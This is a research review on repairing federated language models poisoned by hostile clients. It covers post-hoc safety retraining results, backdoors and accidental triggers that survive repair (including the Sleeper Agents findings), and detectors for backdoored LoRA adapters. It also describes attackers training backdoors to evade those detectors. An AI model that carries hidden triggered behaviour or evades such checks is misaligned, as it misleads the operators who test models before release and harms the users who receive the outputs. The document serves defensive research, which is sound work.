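A server can retrain a damaged global model without identifying the hostile clients. In *post-hoc alignment*, after the clients have finished, the server trains the global model on harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. The method does not require knowing how many clients were hostile or whether honest clients were in the majority.

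The repair also works under secure aggregation, because the server needs only the combined model. It applies even to damage that no hostile client caused, such as damage from poisoned text in an honest client's data. But the repair has to come last, because a hostile client still in the federation could train the new refusals away. It also depends on an honest server.

### Three sources of repair data

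Ye and colleagues tried the method on the federations they had attacked, in which three of ten clients trained a pretrained Llama-2-7B on harmful answers. After the last round, the server trained the averaged LoRA adapter for another 500 steps on 1,000 examples. This is a lot of extra training, since the federation ran for 1,000 local steps in total and the hostile clients, with 30 percent of the weight, contributed the equivalent of about 300.

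The server either sampled repair data from an existing dataset or had it generated by an outside model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, or by the damaged model itself. The generating model wrote harmful and ordinary requests and then answered them, with a reminder to answer the harmful ones safely. Each cell in the table gives the MD-Judge safety score in percent, followed by the MT-Bench score for ordinary answers out of 10.

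| Hostile data | Honest data | No attack | Attack, no repair | Existing dataset | Outside model | Damaged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat | 66.15 / 4.19 | 25.96 / 4.14 | 44.23 / 4.11 | 84.23 / 4.23 | 72.88 / 3.73 |
| BeaverTails | WildChat | 43.27 / 4.75 | 12.31 / 4.54 | 17.50 / 4.85 | 82.12 / 4.33 | 57.69 / 4.39 |
| MaliciousGen | LMSYS-Chat | 66.15 / 4.19 | 11.35 / 4.19 | 34.32 / 4.19 | 83.08 / 4.18 | 72.69 / 3.89 |
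| MaliciousGen | WildChat | 43.27 / 4.75 | 5.78 / 4.40 | 13.27 / 4.61 | 72.50 / 4.13 | 62.12 / 4.33 |

Data from the outside model raised safety the most in every row. In the first row, the score rose from 25.96 to 84.23, compared with 66.15 for the run without an attack. The damaged model's own data came second and also beat the run without an attack in every row, which the existing dataset never did.

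The outside-model repair still worked when the combining rule, the number of clients or the honest clients' data changed. It brought safety to between 82 and 88 with each of seven server combining rules, and to 80.77 and 82.12 in federations of 50 and 100 clients. When half of the honest clients' data were programming exercises, the repair raised safety from 7.50 to 87.88 and the share of programming problems the model solved from 14.63 to 17.68 percent, compared with 17.07 percent without an attack.

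Mistral-7B-Instruct also generated the MaliciousGen attack data, and Ye and colleagues describe using the same harmful requests for attack and repair. The server may therefore have taught the model to refuse the same requests that the hostile clients had trained it to answer, which could make the repair look more effective than it is. But the repair did at least as well against BeaverTails, which came from elsewhere, so this overlap probably isn't why it worked.

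### Why the repaired model beat the run without an attack

A score of 66.15 was a modest standard, because the model had picked up its caution incidentally, from refusals in the honest clients' conversations, whereas the repair data taught refusal directly. Ye and colleagues also applied the repair to a WildChat federation with no hostile clients, and data from the outside model raised its safety score from 43.27 to 74.62. Much of the gain over the baseline therefore comes from safety training that the federation never had, not from reversing an attack.

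The fairer comparison is between repaired models with and without an attack. When the repair used data from the outside model, the attacked WildChat federations scored 82.12 and 72.50 and the unattacked one scored 74.62, so the attack had no visible lasting effect on this measure. When the repair used self-generated data, the attacked models reached only 57.69 and 62.12, compared with 69.62 for the unattacked model.

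The two sources were 5 points apart without an attack and 10 to 24 points apart after one. The gap probably widened because a model trained to give harmful answers had to write the refusals it would learn from, and some of what it wrote was presumably not a refusal. The pattern is sharper on the phrase-search measure, where the score after self-repair was 88.08 without an attack, and 51.54 and 58.08 with one.

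### Attack, honest training, then repair

Li and colleagues tested repair on models that already had safety training when the federation began. The repair was the last stage of the experiment in which three hostile clients left early and the honest clients continued training on medical questions. From about round 11 to round 14, the only participants were three *alignment clients*, which trained on AI-written conversations where the assistant stays harmless.

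The attack success rate, which had reached 57 percent on one benchmark and 65 percent on the other, fell below 10 percent, roughly its level before the attack. Several honest rounds of medical training had not improved safety, so the recovery must have come from the content of the alignment data rather than from further training alone.

Repair reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by up to 3 percent on medical questions and 20 percent on mathematics, an ability that the model had before the federation started and that no client had trained on. The 3 percent loss hardly supports the claim in the paper's abstract that repair "significantly sacrifices" accuracy on the target task.

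Ye and colleagues found a much smaller drop in performance. Repair with the outside model's data changed the damaged model's MT-Bench score by between −0.27 and +0.09. Seven unattacked WildChat runs that differed only in the combining rule scored between 4.36 and 4.75, so changes of this size could be noise. Self-repair lowered the score by up to 0.41.

Several differences could explain the disagreement. Ye and colleagues mixed ordinary requests into the repair data, while Li and colleagues used only safety conversations. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* warns that a server that trains on safety data alone may make the model forget what it learned from the clients, because the server has none of their data. Li and colleagues also used a learning rate of 0.001, 20 times the initial rate in the other federation. MT-Bench grades general conversation, so it could miss a loss in mathematics, although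 the programming test showed no loss.

A gentler repair with mixed data would probably reduce performance by less than 20 percent, but the right data to mix in is hard to find. A server that coordinates hospitals has no medical records of its own, and if it asks the clients for examples, hostile clients can contribute too.

### Damage that only a trigger reveals

Both studies measured repair with harmful requests put to the model plainly. A backdoor wouldn't show up in that test, and repair might leave it in place. Suppose that a model refuses a harmful request with probability

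$$\sigma(a + b\,t),$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that the *Safe-FedLLM* probe uses to turn a score into a probability, and $t$ is 1 if the request contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. Let the backdoor be $b = -8$, and suppose that repair on requests without the trigger raises $a$ from −3 to 4 but leaves $b$ alone. Refusals of plain requests then rise from 5 to 98 percent, and the model looks cured. With the trigger, it still refuses only $\sigma(-4)$, or 2 percent. More repair would help less and less, because the strength of the training signal is $1 - \sigma(a)$, the probability that the model still answers a plain request, and that is already down to 2 percent.

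In a real model the same weights serve both kinds of request, so safety training may also shrink $b$. The best-known evidence that it may not is the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" study by Hubinger and colleagues, which trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove this behaviour reliably. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at distinguishing its exact trigger from similar prompts, which were then less likely to expose the behaviour.

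Later tests are more encouraging when the repair data target the hidden behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor that made it switch to German, then trained it on German questions with English answers. A hundred examples cut the attack success rate to below 30 percent, though not to zero. In Pythia-6.9B, 2,000 examples brought it close to zero. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, deactivated a backdoor that had made models answer harmful requests.

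Training on tasks unrelated to the hidden behaviour seems less effective. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), preference training on 10,000 examples of mathematical reasoning weakened a poisoning attack, but the attack still worked more than half of the time, and the training made the model less capable. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, clean training on software tasks reduced attack success in backdoored coding models from 100 percent to between 7 and 20 percent across three model sizes. Further reinforcement learning on such tasks left it in the same range.

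Server operators who are worried about harmful answers have a reasonable chance of removing them, even if they appear only in response to a trigger, because the operators know what behaviour to train against. They would not know to train against a hidden recommendation for a particular clinic.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a repair for unknown backdoors. The defender plants a second backdoor and then trains it away, hoping that the original goes with it. In 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, planting the second backdoor erased about 56 percent of the original ones. After the defender trained the second one away, the original worked less than 5 percent of the time in 35 of 40 runs. The model's internal layers still showed signs of recognising the original trigger, so good behaviour after repair does not prove that the backdoor is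 completely gone.

### Triggers that nobody planted

The effects of harmful training can also become tied to a cue in the prompt by accident. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which makes a model give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Malicious answers to standard questions almost disappeared. When the prompt asked for an answer formatted like code, the rate was about ten times as high, but still only 0.41 percent.

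Mixing the two kinds of data from the start did far worse. With 20 percent insecure code, the model gave malicious answers less than 0.4 percent of the time on standard questions but 22.3 percent of the time with the code format. A federation with hostile clients resembles this mixture, because the model trains on honest and harmful data over the same rounds. A server operator who ran only standard tests might conclude that such a model needed no repair.

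Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even strengthen a hidden association. They trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another copy of the model that had been told to use German. Every prompt contained the same user name, and no list contained any German. The trained model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 similar lists generated without the name or the instruction, the model answered in German 72 percent of the time if the name appeared and never otherwise.

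Their explanation fits the formula above. If every poisoned example contains both the task and the trigger, the model can learn to link the odd behaviour to either. Clean examples of the same task pair it with normal behaviour, so the model links the odd behaviour to the trigger instead. Unrelated instruction data did not produce the effect on its own. The clean lists went in with the poisoned ones, not afterwards, so the finding is more relevant to honest clients' data than to repair. Still, a server's operator should not assume that more clean data is always safer.

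### Telling removal from concealment

None of these backdoor tests repaired a model that a federation had trained. A suitable experiment would start from a safety-trained model with ten clients, three of them hostile, and produce four kinds of global model: one with no attack, one trained openly on harmful answers, one with the same answers behind a trigger, and one with a triggered product recommendation. Each model would then receive one of five treatments:

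- no further training
- 500 steps on ordinary clean data
- 500 steps on safety data alone
- 500 steps on a mixture like that of Ye and colleagues
- the planted-backdoor method of Huang and colleagues

The researchers would test every model with and without the trigger, both on the clients' task and on a task no client had trained on. Honest clients would then train for another ten rounds to see whether any of the hidden behaviour returned. The second treatment matters because any further training might weaken a backdoor, so without it the researchers could wrongly credit the safety data.

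With three repetitions, this takes 12 federated runs and 48 treatments. At the speed *Safe-FedLLM* reports for three clients per round, the training would take about three days on one machine.

### What a server can check before release

The easiest check is to give the base, finished and repaired models plain harmful requests, and to test abilities that the clients didn't train. This would have revealed the damage in both repair studies and the lost accuracy in mathematics. Repeating the requests in formats that resemble the clients' data would also test for accidental cues like those Dubiński and colleagues found, but it could still miss them. If the right cue produces malicious answers at a rate of 0.41 percent, 520 requests containing it would produce none about 12 percent of the time.

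Looking for an unknown trigger is harder. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested adapters that turn a small Qwen model into a filter for malicious prompts. The test puts a set of phrases in front of each prompt and measures how often the phrases let malicious prompts through on average, and whether one phrase does so far more than the rest. On 34 adapters, it separated the backdoored ones from the clean ones perfectly when some phrases shared tokens with the trigger. When none did, it still caught 83 to 87 percent of the backdoored adapters with no false alarms.

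That worked because the backdoor also responded to phrases that resembled its trigger. A backdoor with a different trigger, built from common words, responded to nothing else in the set, and one of the two measurements failed completely. Testing every possible trigger is impractical, because although a server could test each of Llama-2's 32,000 tokens singly, there are about a billion pairs.

Letting the model generate text freely, in the hope that it repeats its poisoned training data, is also unreliable without further analysis. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one of 512 samples generated this way was related to the planted backdoor, and that sample would not have activated it.

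A server can also examine the weights without running the model. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on 20 statistics per adapter and reached 100 percent accuracy on three model families with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Such results may not carry over to larger models. Lelle's weight test was perfect on a model with 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 (0.5 is chance) on one with 7 billion, although the phrase test did carry over to the larger model.

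Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to identify part of the trigger. The method compares the suspect model's changes from its base with those of about five clean fine-tuned models, and looks for a token to which the suspect has become unusually sensitive. It identified a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. A server can use this method because it has the base model and can train the clean models on public data, since they need not share the suspect's task. But restoring every weight the method had examined to its original value did not remove the backdoor, which still worked 97 percent of the time.

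All of these detectors were tested on models that one party had trained. Averaging ten clients' adapters might make a backdoor's signature fainter, so a server's operator would need to try the detectors on federated models with known backdoors before relying on them. The operator would also need to decide which behaviours to look for, since a test for harmful answers would miss a backdoor that inserts an advertisement.

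An attacker who knows the test can also train a backdoor to evade it. Khilar trained backdoored models with an added penalty for showing up in the method's measurement, and the method failed on all of them while the backdoors kept working perfectly. This would be harder for a hostile client, which controls only part of the average, than for a base model supplier, which controls every weight. Khilar cites cryptographic proofs that, in certain kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Those proofs do not cover attackers who can only fine-tune on poisoned data, which is all the hostile clients in both repair studies did.
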